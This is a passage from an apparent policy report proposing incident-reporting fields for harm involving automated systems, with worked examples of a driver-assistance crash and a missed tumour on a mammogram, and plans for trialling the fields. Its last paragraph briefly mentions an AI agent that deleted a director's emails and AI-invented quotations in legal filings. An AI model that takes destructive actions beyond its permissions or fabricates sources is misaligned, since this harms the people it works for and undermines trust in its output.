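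To link an incident to exposure, the form would use the system's version, the month and the place. These would identify a row in a separate table, where the company enters how many miles or scans that version handled there that month, so the reporter wouldn't need to know any mileage. NHTSA rejected mileage reporting as a burden, and that objection is reasonable for millions of private cars. But robotaxi companies and hospitals with digital scanners already have most of the figures, so it makes sense to start with them.

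### Two completed forms

In the first invented incident, a Level 2 car steering itself through roadworks at dusk follows an old lane line towards a barrier. The driver looks up and pulls the wheel two seconds before the car hits the barrier, and she breaks her collarbone. The second incident is the earlier case of the tumour that showed as a faint shadow on the mammogram and that a program and a radiologist both missed.

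| Field | Level 2 crash | Missed tumour |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Steering and speed control, version 8.4 | Mammogram reader, version 3.1 |
| State at fixed times | 30 seconds before: both on. Five seconds before: both on. Impact: speed control only | On when the radiologist read the scan, with its result displayed |
| What the system did | Steered towards the barrier, gave no alert | Flagged nothing (score 38, threshold 40) |
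| What the person did | Tried to override it | Followed it: reported the scan as normal |
| Contribution | System: likely. Driver: likely. Old lane line: likely | Program: possible. Radiologist: possible |
| Evidence | System: log. Driver: log and witness. Lane line: inference from photographs | Program's score: log. Both grades: inference |
| Missing answers | Where the driver was looking: cannot be known. Whether she had used the system there before: not asked | Whether the radiologist saw the result before forming a view: cannot be known. Whether this version misses more tumours than the last: pending, due in June |
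| Incident number | From the police, and the carmaker repeats it to NHTSA | From the hospital, and the manufacturer repeats it to FDA |
| Link to exposure | Miles with version 8.4 engaged in that state that month | Scans that version 3.1 read at that hospital that year |

An officer using NHTSA's model form could correctly enter "driver assistance", Level 1, as the level engaged in the crash, since only the speed control was on at impact. The officer would record the driver's actions as something like "Failed to Keep in Proper Lane". On the new form, an analyst can see that the system was steering five seconds before impact and took the car towards the barrier. The driver still gets a grade of "likely" because, according to the log, the barrier was in view for six seconds and she did nothing for the first four.

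The grades for the scan took more work. The hospital mixed the scan with 50 others and gave the set to two radiologists who didn't know the outcome. One of them marked the shadow, so a different reading might have found the tumour earlier, but that is far from certain. The hospital also ran version 3.1 on the image again and got the same score. If the program had flagged the shadow, the radiologist might have called the woman back or dismissed the flag.

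This report alone would not justify changing anything. But if the hospital completes the form for 60 such cancers and finds that 15 had scores between 35 and 40, it has a reason to ask how many more false alarms a lower threshold would cause. It will only collect those 60 reports if every late diagnosis triggers the form, whether or not anyone suspects a problem with the program.

### Trying out the form

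A trial should start with the wording, and NHTSA designed a good model for this while preparing the sixth edition of its crash form. State forms matched less than half of the fifth edition, and NHTSA wanted to know why. Its *Supporting Statement for the MMUCC Study (Part B)* describes a plan to survey four officers from each of 397 police jurisdictions, asking their opinions of the fields and testing how accurately they filled them in.

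In NHTSA's *MMUCC Evaluation Survey A* (2023), officers code several described crashes, then rate individual fields on whether the definition is clear, whether they could collect the answer at the scene, whether it rests on fact or speculation, and whether the number of codes is reasonable. One of these fields covers automated driving systems, but none of the described crashes involves one. The survey could therefore show whether officers felt able to fill in the field, but not whether they would do so correctly. This gap is serious because officers' confidence may not match their accuracy. The participants may also have been keener than average, because police chiefs were to nominate them.

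A trial of the nine fields should therefore have reporters fill them in for incident descriptions whose correct answers are known. Some incidents should involve no automated system, and others should have one running nearby that played no part in the harm, like the cart moving away down its own aisle. Thirty officers or nurses would probably be enough to expose the worst wording, especially if they explain their answers as they go.

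Next, two people should independently code a few hundred old reports. This shows which fields produce agreement and how the old codes map to the new ones. Coders should agree much more often on a plain fact, such as whether the system was on, than on the grade for contribution. If they don't, the field's definition is probably at fault. Many old reports won't contain the answer, which is useful to know before anyone promises to show a trend.

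Agreement between two coders doesn't show that their answers are right, since both can make the same mistake. To check that, the trial has to compare reports with logs. Britain's Department for Transport's *Contributory factors in fatal collisions* made a similar comparison for deaths in 2021, using collision reference numbers to match the factors police first recorded with those the later investigation established. It warns that the two records had different layouts, one listing factors for each participant and the other for the whole collision, which may have affected the results. To avoid this, a trial should use the same fields both times.

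The comparison needs a large number of cases. With logs from 100 crashes in which the system was engaged, the trial could estimate the share that officers detect to within about ten percentage points. False entries are rarer and harder to measure. If officers wrongly record a system in 10 of 1,000 other crashes, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. In the earlier example, raising this rate from 1% to 2% halved the corrected share of crashes.

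Finally, a trial should measure how long the form takes to complete. American police write up six million crashes a year, so one extra minute on each comes to 100,000 hours. Some of that time is spent at the roadside, where officers are in danger, and AAMVA (2023) urged NHTSA to consider their safety when it revised the model. The fifth edition already has 116 fields, of which officers collect 77 at the scene. The trial should also check whether officers who answer the new questions about software start skipping older ones, such as the one about seat belts.

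### One box or a separate form

Nine fields are too many to fill in for every crash, fall and wrong dose, since most of these incidents involve no relevant automated system. One solution is a separate, detailed form for AI incidents. Another is a single box on every general form.

The separate form gives investigators the detail they need to find a defect. But someone has to suspect the machine before choosing that form, so it would miss reports from the supervisor who saw only a pallet and the nurse who saw only a doctor's signature. It also provides no comparison group of incidents without automation. The box covers both kinds of incident, takes seconds to fill in, and reminds the reporter to ask whether a system was involved. But a tick records only that a system was in use, and reporters will sometimes get even that wrong.

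It is probably best to put the box on the general form and have a "yes" open the other fields, with software filling in as many as it can. The box might read, "Was an automated system in use during the task or in the 30 seconds before the harm?", and the reporter could answer "yes", "no", "not asked", "cannot be known" or "pending". The wording should avoid "AI" and the SAE levels, because general forms change slowly. Britain typically reviews its collision form every five to ten years, and the Department for Transport's *STATS19 review update and future plans* gives no date for the next review. More detailed codes can go in the follow-up questions, which an agency can revise more often, ideally by adding new codes beneath the old ones so that the old totals still add up.

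To find the cases that reporters miss, the agency could complete the detailed fields for a random sample of the reports marked "no". Suppose 10,000 reports come in and 300 are marked "yes", of which 240 prove correct. Staff then check 500 of the 9,700 marked "no" and find that a system was in use in ten of them. That suggests about 194 missed cases, which, added to the 240 confirmed ones, gives a total of about 430 rather than 300. Because the estimate rests on only ten cases, the number missed could be as low as 90 or as high as 360, but without the sample the agency could not estimate it at all. Checking 500 reports also takes much less work than having every reporter complete all nine fields.

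A separate AI form is still necessary for harm that no general form covers. No police officer or nurse was there to write up the Hugging Face break-in, the invented quotations in legal filings or the agent that deleted a director's emails. The AI form should use the same fields and numbering as the general forms, so that an analyst counts an incident only once when it appears in both.
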